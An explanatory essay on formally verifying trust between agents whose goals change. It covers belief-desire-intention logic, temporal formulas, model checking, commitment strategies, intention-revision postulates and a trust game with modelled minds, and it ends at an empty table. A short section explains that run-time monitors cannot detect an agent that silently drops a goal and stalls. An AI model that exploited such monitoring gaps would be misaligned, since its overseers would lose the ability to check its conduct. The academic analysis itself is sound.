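# Verifying trust between agents whose goals can change

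## Agents, goals and what a formal guarantee says

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system behaves as its designers or users require. Engineers apply it to computer chips and software, and since the late 1990s a growing number of researchers have applied it to agents. An agent is a program, robot or person that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and has goals. An agent that relies on another seeks a guarantee about what the other will do, but the other may change its goals after the guarantee is given.

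In a hospital, robot A prepares doses of a drug in the pharmacy and robot B carries them to the ward. B's current goal is to deliver a dose. An engineer proves, from B's program and the floor plan, that B will bring the dose to the ward. Halfway there, B's battery reading drops, so B switches its goal to recharging and takes the dose to the charging bay. The proof is correct, but it established a conditional (if B intends to deliver, the dose arrives), and the condition stopped being true when B's goal changed.

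### Belief, goal and intention

A belief is something the agent takes to be true about the world, itself or other agents. It may be false, for example if B's battery gauge is faulty. A goal is a state of affairs the agent wants to bring about. B can have several goals at once, such as having a dose on the ward and a full battery. An intention is the goal or plan the agent is currently committed to and acting on. An agent's mental state consists of its beliefs, goals and intention at one moment.

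The usual explanation of why agents need intentions as well as goals comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who treated intentions as parts of partial plans that shape the agent's later reasoning (Bratman 1987). Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned this theory into a design for artificial agents. They start from the fact that thinking takes time, and that the world can change meanwhile in ways that undermine the assumptions behind the thinking. An agent that weighed all its options afresh at every moment could never keep up with these changes, so their agent commits to plans. For example, someone who has planned to attend a meeting stops asking what to do with the afternoon. She works out how to get there, ignores options that would make her miss it, and plans the rest of her day on the assumption that she will be there.

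In their design, a filter discards options that conflict with the agent's existing plans before the agent spends any effort weighing them. A second mechanism, the filter override, lets a conflicting option through if it matches a problem or opportunity to which the designer has made the agent sensitive. The agent may then reconsider its old intention and still keep it, so Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, separates reconsidering an intention from revising it. His example is a traveller who has train tickets and a hotel booked for a Broadway musical, and then learns that a favourite artist will play near Washington. Here a new option prompts the traveller to reconsider, but a new belief (the theatre has postponed the musical) or a changed desire (the traveller no longer enjoys musicals) could do the same.

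A can predict B only because B is committed to its task. But the override is there on purpose, so B will sometimes drop the task even when it is working perfectly. If B never reconsidered, it would carry the dose to a ward that the staff had already evacuated. Cariani points out that the override must take less computation than full deliberation, or there would be no point in having it, and that it therefore cannot perfectly predict what deliberation would decide. I think his account implies that, to predict B's changes of mind, A would need to know what triggers B's override as well as what B values.

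### States, transitions and formulas about time

To prove anything about B, an engineer first needs a model. The usual kind consists of states, which are snapshots of everything the model keeps track of, and transitions, which are the steps the system can take from one state to another. A run, or path, is an endless sequence of states linked by transitions. If B's intention can change, the state has to record it. Four states are enough for the hospital:

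| State | Where the dose is | B's intention | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | in the pharmacy | deliver | Carrying |
| Carrying | on B, in the corridor | deliver | Delivered, Diverted |
| Delivered | on the ward | none | Delivered |
| Diverted | on B, at the charger | recharge | Diverted |

The last two states lead only to themselves, because runs never end.

A specification is the property to be guaranteed, written as a formula in a language such as temporal logic, which has operators for when something holds. "Next" refers to the following state. In an example from Roskilde University, a traffic light that has just gone from red to orange must be green in the next state. Repeating "next" reaches only a fixed number of steps ahead, so statements about the whole future need other operators. Brno University of Technology's *Temporal Logics* defines "eventually" to mean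 that a property holds from some state of the path, and "always" to mean that it holds from every state. "Until" joins two properties: the second holds from some state, and the first holds from every state before that. This is stricter than everyday English, since "B carries the dose until it is on the ward" is false on any run where the dose never gets there.

The standard letters are X for next, F for eventually, G for always and U for until. A formula of linear time describes a single run, and a system satisfies it if every run does. One that A might want is

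G (asked → F delivered)

or, read aloud: always, if A has asked for a delivery, then eventually the dose is on the ward.

Time can also branch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* describes the picture as a tree, with a fixed past and several possible futures. Branching-time logics add two letters, A for "on all paths from here" and E for "on some path from here" (the letter A in a formula has nothing to do with robot A). The formula

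AG EF delivered

reads: on every path, at every state, there is some path from there on which the dose eventually reaches the ward. In other words, B never gets into a position from which delivery is impossible. No linear formula can express this, since it compares different futures from the same point. The textbook chapter *Computation Tree Logic* explains that the gap runs both ways for many pairs of logics. Könighofer (2025) gives a robot example, A (GF a → FG ¬c): on every execution, if the robot visits place a infinitely often, it visits place c only finitely often. Linear time handles that one easily, whereas CTL, the basic branching logic, cannot express it. (A larger logic called CTL* covers both.)

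A third kind of formula has a number in it. Suppose that from Carrying, B goes on to the ward with probability 0.9 and turns off to the charger with probability 0.1. Then the formula

P≥0.9 [F delivered]

is true at Waiting. Aloud: with probability at least 0.9, the dose is eventually on the ward. Formulas like this belong to probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL, one of the specification languages that Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, list in their survey of verification for agents built on large language models.

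Specifications also differ in what could prove them false. A safety property states that something bad never happens, for example that B never takes a dose into the charging bay. The finite run Waiting, Carrying, Diverted refutes it, and nothing B does afterwards can undo that. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, such as the dose reaching the ward. No finite run can refute it, however long, because the dose might still arrive at the next step. Adding a deadline turns this into a safety property, because ten steps without a delivery refute "the dose arrives within ten steps". When relying on another agent's promise, it therefore helps to ask for a deadline.

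### Model checking, step by step

Model checking is an automatic, exhaustive test of whether a model satisfies a formula. One example is the formula AF delivered, which means "on all paths, the dose is eventually on the ward". The model used here initially omits the Diverted state, as the engineer's original proof did.

1. The checker marks every state in which the dose is already on the ward. That is Delivered.
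2. It looks for unmarked states whose next states all have a mark, and marks those too. Carrying leads only to Delivered, so it gets a mark.
3. It repeats the second step until nothing new turns up. Waiting leads only to Carrying, so it gets a mark as well.

The starting state, Waiting, is marked, so the formula is true. If Diverted is added back, the checker still marks Delivered, but Carrying has an unmarked next state, so it stays unmarked, and so does Waiting. The procedure stops after one round, and the formula is false.

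The checker then returns a counterexample, a run that breaks the specification. The checker builds this run by starting at Waiting and moving through unmarked states until a state repeats: Waiting, Carrying, Diverted, Diverted, and so on forever. An engineer can see from the run that things went wrong at the change of intention in the corridor.

Suppose B only recharges for a while and then resumes its task, so that Diverted leads back to Carrying instead of to itself. AG EF delivered, which was false before, becomes true because B can always still deliver. AF delivered remains false because the model contains a run on which B turns back to the charger every time. With the same probabilities as before, the chance p of eventual delivery from Carrying satisfies p = 0.9 + 0.1p, so p = 1 and the run on which B always turns back has probability zero.

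Whether A should worry about a run of probability zero depends on why B changes its goal. If the battery dips at random, each time independently of the last, the probability is the better guide. If somebody can cause the diversion at will, the 0.1 has no basis, and the endless loop is a real threat.

### State explosion and the cost of checking

The marking procedure is fast on any model that fits in memory, but models get large very quickly. If B has ten possible positions, four battery levels and a tray that is either full or empty, there are 10 × 4 × 2 = 80 states. Recording which of three intentions B has makes 240. Two such robots together have 240 × 240 = 57,600 states, and three have 13,824,000. Each component multiplies the total because any state of one can occur alongside any state of the others. Computer scientists call this state explosion. Goals increase the total more than intentions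 do. If B may have any combination of ten goals at once, the goals alone multiply the number of states by 1,024.

Plan length has a similar effect. Dantas and colleagues report that the state space grows exponentially with the length of an agent's plan, and that the verified systems in their survey handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. One tool in the survey checks graphs of 5,000 nodes in under a second, but only for a single agent whose workflow is fixed in advance. An agent with changing goals has no such workflow.

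A few terms from complexity theory describe how hard a verification problem can be. A problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. The marking procedure runs in polynomial time because every round except the last marks at least one new state. When an algorithm takes exponential time, each unit added to the input can multiply the number of steps. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Nobody has proved that any of these problems needs more than polynomial time, but the known methods for the hardest of them take exponential time. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

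The complexity of model checking depends on how the input is measured. Dantas and colleagues put branching-time checking for a single agent in polynomial time, measured by the size of the model. With several agents, and the size of their separate descriptions as the measure, the same task is among the hardest problems in PSPACE. The logic is the same, but the input is now three short robot descriptions instead of the thirteen million states they generate. For linear-time formulas, the running time grows with the size of the model multiplied by a factor exponential in the length of the formula, which people tolerate because useful formulas tend to be short.

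Questions about what a group of agents can force to happen become undecidable when its members remember everything they have observed but cannot see one another's states. Dantas and colleagues regard this as the realistic case for language-model agents, which do not observe each other's internal reasoning. The more a logic can express about agents with hidden and changing mental states, the less of it a tool can check. Much of the research is a search for fragments, which are restricted parts of a logic where checking is still possible or fast.

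### What a guarantee depends on

Every guarantee depends on the model it was checked against. The engineer's original model of B had no Diverted state, so the checker's answer, though correct for that model, was wrong for the hospital.

A formal guarantee also depends on the specification. A sound checker applied to the wrong formula gives false assurance, and wrong formulas are common when a machine writes them. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, language models translated planning tasks from English into a formal planning language. The output was grammatical 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time.

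The assumptions about how goals change are part of the model, since a change of goal is a transition like any other, but they deserve separate treatment because they are much harder to get right. An engineer can measure the corridor and test the battery, but A may have no access to B's mind to find out which considerations would make B give up a delivery.

The simplest way to deal with such changes is to forbid them by deleting the transition from Carrying to Diverted, and then prove the delivery for an agent that never changes its intention. The proof is easy but applies only to such agents. A milder approach lets B give up the delivery only under stated conditions. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, defined an agent's commitment by specifying when it can drop its goals.

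Another approach leaves B free to change, and the guarantee either covers every change the model permits or comes with a probability, as in the formula with 0.9 above. When A cannot see B's intention, A must compute a degree of trust from what it has observed.

A guarantee can also hold whatever B's goals are. If the dose is in a locked box that opens only on the ward, nobody can remove it anywhere else, whether B wants to recharge, deliver the dose or sell it. This guarantee is weaker, because it doesn't ensure that the dose reaches the ward.

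Finally, A or the hospital can watch B with a run-time monitor, a program that reports or blocks forbidden actions. This does not require knowing why B's goals change. It works for safety properties, since the monitor can stop B at the door of the charging bay. It is much less useful for liveness properties, such as B eventually making the delivery. If B drops the delivery as a goal, it can stand still in the corridor, and without a deadline the monitor can never report a violation.

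## Rules for when an agent may drop a goal

A proof that B will deliver the dose if it intends to helps little if B is free to drop that intention. One remedy is to specify when an agent may drop a goal, and then prove what follows for every agent that obeys these rules.

Suppose the hospital sends B by road to a clinic across town with one dose in its tray. B has the goal of delivering the dose because the hospital, which owns B, ordered the delivery. The clinic relies on B, but it can't look into B's memory or hear what the hospital tells B.

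### Persistent goals

In 1990 Cohen and Levesque introduced the persistent goal. An agent has p as a persistent goal if it wants p to become true, believes that p is not true yet, and will not drop the goal until it believes either that p is true or that p never will be. A relativised persistent goal also depends on a reason, and the agent may drop the goal if it comes to believe that the reason no longer holds. With a plain persistent goal, B would keep driving after the hospital had cancelled the order, but if B's goal is relative to the order, B may turn back.

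These conditions concern B's beliefs, so a false belief releases B from its commitment just as a true one does. If someone convinces B that the only bridge has collapsed, B can drop its goal without breaking a rule. B can also do so if it leaves the dose in the building next door, believing that building is the clinic. The guarantee therefore depends on how accurate B's sensors are and how well B resists deception.

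### Three commitment strategies

Cohen and Levesque defined intentions in terms of beliefs and goals. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention), Rao and Georgeff (1991) treated intention as just as basic as beliefs and goals, which let them vary the rules for when an agent drops an intention.

In their models, B considers several worlds possible, and each world is a tree of possible futures. B believes a statement if it is true in all of these trees. Each tree contains a smaller tree of only the futures B wants, which in turn contains a still smaller tree of the futures B has chosen to pursue. A statement is a goal of B's if it is true in all the goal trees, and B intends it if it is true in all the intention trees. If every future B has chosen includes a delivery to the clinic, then each tree B believes in must contain at least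 one future that does, so B cannot intend a delivery it does not believe possible.

The three strategies all use "until", but in a weaker sense than the one defined earlier. Weak until, written W here, is also true if the second property never comes about and the first simply holds forever. Let p be "the dose is at the clinic". As before, AF p means that p eventually holds on every path and EF p that it does on at least one. Blind commitment is then

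INTEND(AF p) → A [ INTEND(AF p) W BEL(p) ]

or, aloud: if B intends that the dose will reach the clinic, then on every path B keeps this intention until it believes the dose is there. Single-minded commitment adds a way out:

INTEND(AF p) → A [ INTEND(AF p) W (BEL(p) ∨ ¬BEL(EF p)) ]

B may now also stop once it no longer believes that delivery is possible. Open-minded commitment replaces that belief with a goal:

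INTEND(AF p) → A [ INTEND(AF p) W (BEL(p) ∨ ¬GOAL(EF p)) ]

Here B keeps the intention until it believes it has delivered or until delivery is no longer among its goals.

Rao and Georgeff match single-minded commitment, in an agent whose beliefs are true, with Cohen and Levesque's plain persistent goal, but the two differ when the agent is unsure whether its goal is possible. Suppose B hears a rumour that the bridge is down and no longer knows whether it can make its delivery. Under single-minded commitment B may give up, because it has stopped believing that delivery is possible, but a persistent goal would require it to keep trying, because it does not believe that delivery is impossible either. A persistent goal is therefore the better promise to a clinic in a town where rumours are common.

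### The road closes and the order is cancelled

On the way, B finds that the only road to the clinic is closed until evening. While B waits, the hospital cancels the order. In another version of the story, the hospital doesn't cancel the order, but B learns that the road will never reopen.

| What B learns | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The road is closed until evening | keeps the intention | keeps the intention | keeps it while delivery is still a goal |
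| The hospital has cancelled the order | keeps the intention | keeps the intention | drops it if the goal goes with the order |
| The road is closed for good | keeps the intention, and so cannot accept the news | drops the intention | drops the intention |

Even the single-minded robot must keep its goal during a closure until evening, because EF p has no deadline and B can still reach the clinic tomorrow morning. If the clinic needs the dose by noon, B should intend "at the clinic by noon" instead. With that deadline, the closure makes the goal impossible, so B may drop it and turn round immediately.

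After the cancellation, the single-minded robot still waits for the barrier to lift and then carries the dose across town. This suits the clinic but not the hospital, which owns the robot and wants the dose back. Only the open-minded robot can respond to the hospital's change of mind, and whether it does depends on how its orders affect its goals, which the formula does not specify.

Blind commitment has an odd consequence when the road is permanently closed. B can intend a delivery only if it believes the delivery is possible, and a blindly committed B must keep intending the delivery until it believes it has made it. So even after reading the sign on the way, B must go on believing that there is some way through.

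Rao and Georgeff also allow combinations of these strategies, and single out an agent that is open-minded about its ends and single-minded about its means. If B were such an agent, it would go home when the hospital cancelled, but it would not keep comparing routes once it had picked one.

### What the clinic can conclude

None of the three formulas guarantees that B delivers the dose, because weak until lets B intend the delivery forever without making it. Rao and Georgeff rule this out with an axiom against infinite deferral, INTEND(φ) → AF ¬INTEND(φ), under which an agent eventually stops intending whatever it intends. The blind robot's commitment formula requires that, on every path, B either believes at some point that the dose is at the clinic or intends the delivery forever. The axiom excludes the second case, so B will inevitably come to believe that it has delivered the dose.

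The single-minded robot comes to the same belief on the extra condition that it keeps believing delivery is possible until it believes delivery is done. For the open-minded robot, the condition is that delivery stays among its goals until then. In all three cases, the theorem proves only that B will hold this belief. Proving that B actually delivers the dose requires a further assumption, that whatever B believes is true. Rao and Georgeff call such an agent competent, a term they take from Cohen and Levesque. They admit that real agents will struggle to meet this standard, because it covers beliefs about the future, and suggest limiting it to beliefs about the present or about basic actions.

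Strangely, the delivery follows even though nothing in the argument makes B start its motor. Rao and Georgeff note that their proofs never use the axiom that an agent performs the basic actions it intends, so the result is the same whether or not the agent acts on its intentions. The result depends instead on the ban on infinite deferral, which, added to blind commitment, amounts to assuming that B will one day believe it has succeeded. If the road is closed for good, a competent and blindly committed B that intends the delivery cannot satisfy the axioms, and the theorem is true of it only because no such robot exists.

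An agent cannot enforce the extra conditions either, since B does not decide whether the road stays open. A third theorem replaces them with conditions on B's own conduct. At every moment B must intend, and so perform, some basic action, and performing it must not make B stop believing that delivery is possible. If B believes before turning left that delivery will still be possible afterwards, it must still believe so after turning left. A single-minded B that meets these conditions will come to believe that it has delivered, and if it is competent it will have done so. Rao and Georgeff think it reasonable to expect such steady beliefs in a world free of surprises. A barrier across the road is a surprise, so the theorem does not cover the case that matters most to the clinic.

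The same theorem deals with an old puzzle about planning agents. If B concludes from a good plan that the dose will arrive, it might decide that nothing is left to do and drop the intention. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, B can conclude only that the dose will arrive if B keeps performing its intended actions, so that conclusion gives it no reason to stop.

A commitment formula is a safety property, so a violation happens at a definite moment and nothing later can undo it. B violates single-minded commitment, for example, if it drops its intention while it believes the dose is undelivered and the road is open. The ban on deferral is a liveness property, so no violation can be confirmed at any given moment, because B might still act later. Someone who could see B's beliefs and intentions could therefore catch B breaking its commitment but not deferring forever. The clinic can't see B's beliefs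 or intentions, so it could catch neither violation.

If the clinic learns that a single-minded B has given up, it knows that B either believed the dose had been delivered or no longer believed delivery was possible, and it can ask what B saw. An open-minded B may have given up simply because it no longer had the goal, which tells the clinic almost nothing. The usual complaint about open-minded commitment is that it suits the owner, who wants to be able to call the robot back, but gives others little assurance.

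A relativised persistent goal does better here. Rao and Georgeff liken it to the commitment of a competent, open-minded agent, but it names the reason whose loss would release B. If that reason is the hospital's order, the clinic can ask the hospital to tell it of any cancellation. Open-minded commitment puts no limit on why the goal goes. (A rule can also restrict which beliefs an agent must have before it takes up a goal in the first place; such guards belong to the next section's model.)

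The clinic should also be careful about what exactly B is committed to. Rao and Georgeff designed their logic so that an agent need not intend the side effects of what it intends. Their example, which goes back to Cohen and Levesque, is a patient who intends to have a tooth filled and believes that this always hurts, but does not intend the pain. Suppose B has always brought its doses in an insulated box, and the clinic has come to rely on the boxes. B may believe that every delivery leaves a box behind but not intend to leave one. If B finds a way to deliver the dose without a box, its commitment to deliver the dose doesn't entitle the clinic to a box.

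### Revising several intentions at once

B usually has more than one task. The commitment strategies govern one intention at a time and don't cover what happens to the others when B takes on a new one. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this problem using a household robot called Bobby, which goes through three versions of its software. The first version switches to each new task as it arrives, so it never brings its owner any beer. The second keeps its tasks but leaves each to the last moment. When an open bridge delays it, it reaches the shop minutes after closing time, and there is no dinner. A ban on infinite deferral would not rule out this version, because its delays are all finite. The third can schedule tasks but not reschedule them. After promising to go shopping at two, it accepts a three-hour cleaning job at noon, and again there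 is no dinner.

In 2007, van der Hoek, Jamroga and Wooldridge studied how an agent revises its intentions together with its beliefs, since an intention depends on what the agent believes about the future and its own abilities. In 2009, Yoav Shoham proposed treating this revision as database management. A planner, whose workings the theory does not specify, enters observations in one database and intended actions in another. Each database must be consistent in itself and with the other. Van Zee and Doder (2016), in *AGM-Style Revision of Beliefs and Intentions from a Database Perspective*, report that Shoham and two colleagues developed the idea into a calendar application, Timeful, which Google bought in 2015.

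An intention in Shoham's scheme is an action with a time, such as (clinic, 10) for a trip to the clinic at ten o'clock. If B intends an action, it must believe that the action's results will follow. It does not have to believe that the action's preconditions will hold, as long as it does not believe that they will fail. So B may plan the ten o'clock trip, and plan its afternoon around having made it, before finding out whether the road is open. Van Zee and colleagues call beliefs that depend on intentions in this way weak beliefs, and all others strong beliefs. If B tells the clinic "the dose will be there by eleven", it may be reporting a weak belief, so the clinic should ask what B has checked.

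Icard, Pacuit and Shoham turned this scheme into a logic in 2010. In their logic, an agent's intentions cohere with its beliefs if the agent considers it possible that the preconditions of all its intended actions hold. van Zee and Doder show that this test is too permissive, using the example of a researcher who intends to go to a workshop and then a conference but has money for only one. If she stays at home during the workshop, she has enough money for the workshop when it starts and enough for the conference when that starts. Both preconditions hold on that path, so her intentions pass the test, although she cannot carry out both. They fix this by giving each sequence of actions its own precondition. The precondition for the workshop followed by the conference is enough money for both, which she does not have.

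The repair can make the coherence formula long. If B intends one action at ten o'clock and another at two, and each step lasts an hour, the formula has to list every way of filling the three steps in between. With ten possible actions, that makes 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 alternatives. Van Zee and Doder acknowledge this computational drawback and mention a notation that would avoid the long list.

### Which delivery survives

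Theories of revision usually consist of postulates, which are conditions that any reasonable way of changing one's mind should meet. The standard postulates for belief come from Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), whose initials give AGM theory its name. Katsuno and Mendelzon (1991) restated them as six. The first four require the agent to accept the new information, and simply to add it if it is compatible with what the agent already believed. They also require the result to be consistent whenever the new information is, and not to depend on wording. The last two relate learning two things at once to learning one and then adding the other.

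Katsuno and Mendelzon also proved a representation theorem, which states that a method satisfies the postulates exactly when the agent using it ranks all situations by plausibility and, on learning φ, believes whatever is true in the most plausible situations where φ holds. Suppose B learns only that the road is closed. If it ranks roadworks as more plausible than a collapsed bridge, it will conclude that the closure is temporary, and a single-minded B will wait. With the opposite ranking, which the six postulates also allow, it will go home.

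van Zee and colleagues keep these postulates for strong beliefs and add five for intentions. Let I be B's current intentions, i a new one, and I′ the set that B has after the revision.

- P1: I′ coheres with B's beliefs.
- P2: If i on its own coheres with B's beliefs, then I′ contains i.
- P3: If I and i together cohere with B's beliefs, B keeps them all.
- P4: I′ contains nothing that was not in I or i.
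- P5: B could not put back any of the intentions it dropped without making the set incoherent.

When B receives a new fact and a new intention together, it first revises its beliefs, ignoring its intentions, and then revises its intentions. This order prevents wishful thinking, such as B continuing to believe that the road is open because it plans to use it.

Suppose B has charge for two trips and intends (clinic, 10) and (laboratory, 12). B then learns that the road to the clinic is gone, and no new order comes in. P1 requires B to drop the clinic trip, and P5 requires it to keep the laboratory trip as long as it still believes that trip is possible. The laboratory can thus prove that B will still intend to make its delivery after learning about the clinic road.

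The clinic is in a worse position if the road is open and the hospital instead adds a third trip, (hospice, 11). B does not have enough charge for all three trips. P2 requires B to include the hospice, P1 allows at most one other trip, and P5 requires one. B therefore keeps the hospice and either the clinic or the laboratory, but the postulates do not determine which. Van Zee and colleagues also prove a representation theorem, which states that a method satisfies the postulates exactly when it is given by a ranking of situations and a selection function that picks the intentions to keep. The clinic would have to know B's selection function to find out whether its dose is coming.

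The clinic can still prove a few things from the postulates alone. If a new errand is compatible with all of B's others, B keeps the clinic trip. If B drops the clinic trip, B's beliefs must imply that it couldn't make that trip as well as the ones it kept, and the clinic can ask B to show this. But P2 always gives priority to the new intention, even if B has to drop all its others to make room. Two intentions may not share a time, so anyone who can give B orders can make it break an earlier promise by giving it an order for the same time that it can carry out. For example, such an order for the hospice at ten o'clock would always displace a clinic trip at that time.

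van Zee and colleagues defend P2 on the ground that the decision to accept a new intention comes before the revision, and they note that a version without this priority is possible. That is fair as a division of labour, but it moves the clinic's problem into the planner, about which the theory has nothing to prove. The planner also has to find B another hour for a trip it has dropped. An intention here is an action at a time, with no persistent goal behind it, so once (clinic, 10) is gone the postulates do not require B to try again at eleven.

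Coherence can also hold an agent to intentions that it can fulfil only by means nobody wanted. In an example from van Zee and colleagues, Bobby intends to buy food now and cleaning equipment two steps later, but has too little money for both. The two intentions still cohere if Bobby could rob a bank in between. If there is no other way to pay for both, Bobby's intentions and beliefs imply that it will rob the bank. P3 makes this worse because it forbids Bobby to drop either purchase while the robbery remains possible. Anyone who relies on such an agent to keep its commitments needs a separate guarantee about the means it may use.

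The five postulates deal with adding an intention and restoring coherence, and do not obviously cover a cancelled order. Shapiro, Lespérance and Levesque come closer to covering one in their work on goal change in the situation calculus, a logic that describes each situation by the sequence of actions that led to it. They treat requests and cancellations as actions: a request can give the agent a goal, and a cancellation can remove it. Someone with a full record of the hospital's requests and cancellations can then try to derive which goals B still has. The clinic does not have this record because it does not receive the hospital's messages.

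These results all describe agents that obey the rules, but none shows that B does. No real robot could follow some of the rules. For example, Rao and Georgeff's agents believe and intend every logical truth, a defect which they concede and which most logics of this type share. The representation theorems help an engineer who is building B, because a robot that really uses a plausibility ranking and a suitable selection function will satisfy the postulates by construction. A clinic dealing with a robot somebody else built can't rely on the theorems and would need to see the code, because agent programming languages differ in how they handle a goal when a plan fails.

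## A model in which goals and intentions change

A commitment rule limits what B may do with its goals, but a model checker can test B against such a rule only if B's goals appear in the model. The simplest way to include them is to add a variable for B's goals to the state, like the one for its battery, and to treat every change of goal as an ordinary transition.

### Goals as a state variable

The four-state hospital model already recorded B's intention in this way. Once the state includes the goals too, temporal logic needs no new operators. The formula G (asked → F delivered) does not mention goals, but it covers every sequence of goal changes that the model allows, because the checker tests it on every run and the changes are steps in those runs. A formula can also mention goals directly. For example,

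G (carrying → ¬wants-to-recharge)

means that B never has recharging among its goals while it carries a dose.

Some tools generate models of this kind automatically. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) describes a script that translates agent programs into models for PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems. Each of the agent's beliefs has a variable in the model, and each of its plans has a variable that records how far the agent has got with that plan. Each reasoning cycle updates the beliefs and then the plans. An engineer can name any belief or plan in a specification, so "whenever the agent believes its battery is low, it eventually starts its plan for recharging" can be written as an ordinary formula.

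The drawback is state explosion. Suppose a building with three robots has 1,000 physical states, and each robot may hold any subset of four goals. Each robot then has 16 possible sets of goals, so the three robots have 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 combinations, and the model has 4,096,000 states. That fits in a computer's memory, but with ten goals per robot the model would have about a trillion states.

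The number of transitions also depends on how the engineer models the changes. If all three robots can switch to any goals in a single step, each state has 4,095 possible goal changes, for a total of almost 17 billion. If only one robot can change its goals at a time, each state has 3 × 15 = 45, and the total falls to about 184 million.

An engineer can also leave the model unchanged and vary an agent's goals by naming them in the formula. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (Yadav and Sardina, 2012) presents a logic whose formulas list the plans and starting goals of some agents. A formula is true if a team can force a certain result, given that the listed agents act only on those plans and in pursuit of those goals. In the paper's example, a player has to collect a piece of gold and take it to a depot before an opponent does. To see what would happen if the player had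 started with a different goal, the engineer edits the list and runs the check again. The logic tracks which goals the player has already achieved, but this falls well short of modelling a player that changes its mind.

Deciding which changes to include is a worse problem than the model's size. As in the hospital model, a liveness guarantee fails if B may always turn back. If the engineer removes such changes from the model, the guarantee covers only a B that never makes them. The engineer therefore needs an account of when and why B changes its goals.

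### The trust game

Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017), in *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*, proposed a model that contains such an account, and Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik (2019) extended it in a longer paper with the same title. Both papers use a game from a talk by the roboticist Benjamin Kuipers. Alice has 10 dollars and Bob has 5. If Alice withholds her money, both keep what they have. If she invests it with Bob, he turns the 15 dollars into 40, then either shares it equally or keeps it all.

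| | Bob shares | Bob keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Alice invests | Alice 20, Bob 20 | Alice 0, Bob 40 |
| Alice withholds | Alice 10, Bob 5 | Alice 10, Bob 5 |

If Bob cares only about money, he keeps the 40 dollars, and Alice, who can predict this, doesn't invest. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. Yet Huang and Kwiatkowska point out that most people who play the game in experiments are willing to invest. Kuipers solves this by changing Bob's payoffs. Bob gains 5 if he shares, because he wins Alice's trust, and loses 20 if he keeps the money, because he loses her trust. Sharing is then worth 25 to him and keeping is worth 20, so he shares and Alice can invest. Huang and colleagues leave the payoffs alone and instead model how Bob decides.

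### Adding minds to the game

The model starts from a stochastic multiplayer game, which has a set of agents, a set of states, and a set of actions for each agent. At each step every agent picks an action, and the combination of actions determines the probability of each possible next state. Games in which players take turns also fit, because a waiting player can perform a silent action that does nothing. A version of the trust game that leaves out the agents' minds needs only five states: the start, Alice has withheld, Alice has invested, Bob has kept the money, and Bob has shared it. States carry labels such as "Alice is richer than Bob", which is true after Alice withholds, but the model does not include the money itself.

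Each agent now has a mental state, consisting of a set of goals and exactly one intention. (The model computes beliefs separately, from what the agent has observed.) Huang and colleagues think of goals as attitudes, such as selflessness or a taste for risk, which are broader than "the dose is on the ward". Goals usually stay the same and need not be consistent with each other. Intentions change more often, and they determine behaviour because each one comes with a strategy. A strategy is a rule that fixes the agent's action, or the probability of each action, after every history.

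Alice's goal is to be either passive or active, and her intention follows from it. A passive Alice invests with probability 0.3, and an active Alice with probability 0.9. Bob is either an investor, who wants long-term profits, or an opportunist, who wants quick ones. He can intend to share or to keep, and he always does what he intends. Each player sees and remembers the other's actions but cannot see the other's goals or intention.

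The third step adds changes of mind as transitions of their own. An action changes the physical state and leaves every mental state alone. A mental transition changes one agent's goals or one agent's intention, and nothing else. One run of the trust game goes like this:

1. Alice takes up the goal of being active.
2. Bob takes up the goal of being an investor.
3. Alice invests, which an active Alice does with probability 0.9.
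4. Bob forms the intention to share.
5. Bob shares.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 are mental transitions, while 3 and 5 are actions. Huang and colleagues concede that it looks unnatural for players to choose their goals at the start of a game, and that a model with several starting states, one for each combination of goals, might be more realistic. Their diagram of the game has 39 states with minds included and five without.

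In general, an agent may change its mind at any point, not just at a fixed place in the order of play. Huang and colleagues suggest picturing the model as copies of the original game, one for each combination of mental states. Actions move the system within a copy, and a change of mind moves it to another copy. For the three robots above, there would be 4,096 copies of the 1,000 physical states, so separating the two kinds of transition doesn't make the model smaller.

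Each copy is easy to analyse because Huang and colleagues assume that an agent's mental state determines its next action. Mental states don't change within a copy, so the agents have no choices left and the system moves from state to state with fixed probabilities. Existing model checkers handle such systems well. The trust game departs slightly from this assumption, since Alice's intention determines only how likely she is to invest, but Huang and colleagues note that their results carry over.

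### Legal changes and possible changes

The model restricts changes of mind in two ways. For each state, it lists the goals and intentions that an agent is allowed to switch to, which are called legal changes. It also gives each change a probability that depends on everything that has happened so far, and a change is possible if its probability is positive. Every possible change must be legal, but a legal change may have probability zero. For example, once Alice has invested, Bob may legally intend either to share or to keep, but if he is an opportunist, intending to share is legal and not possible.

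In the hospital, a legal change is one that B's design permits. If the manufacturer built B so that it cannot adopt the goal of selling a dose, that change is illegal in every state. Whether B would ever abandon a delivery to recharge is a question about possible changes, and an engineer has to know how B makes decisions to answer it.

Huang and colleagues also require that if two states look the same to an agent, the same changes are legal in both, for every agent. Alice therefore always knows which changes are legal for Bob, though not which of them he makes. This requirement rules out some restrictions an engineer might want. For example, "an opportunist may not share" can't be a rule about legal changes, because Alice can't see whether Bob is an opportunist. That restriction has to be expressed through the probabilities instead. A guarantee based only on legal changes uses only information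 that Alice has, whereas one based on possible changes depends on facts about Bob that she may have to guess.

### Guards

The probabilities of Bob's changes depend on the whole history, and a repeated game has infinitely many histories, so nobody can write them all down. Huang and colleagues generate them from guards. A guard is a condition that must hold before an agent takes up a goal or an intention. It can refer to labels on the current state and to the agent's own beliefs and trust, and a guard on an intention also depends on the agent's goals. Bob's guards in the trust game are:

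| Bob's goal | Guard on sharing | Guard on keeping |
|---|---|---|
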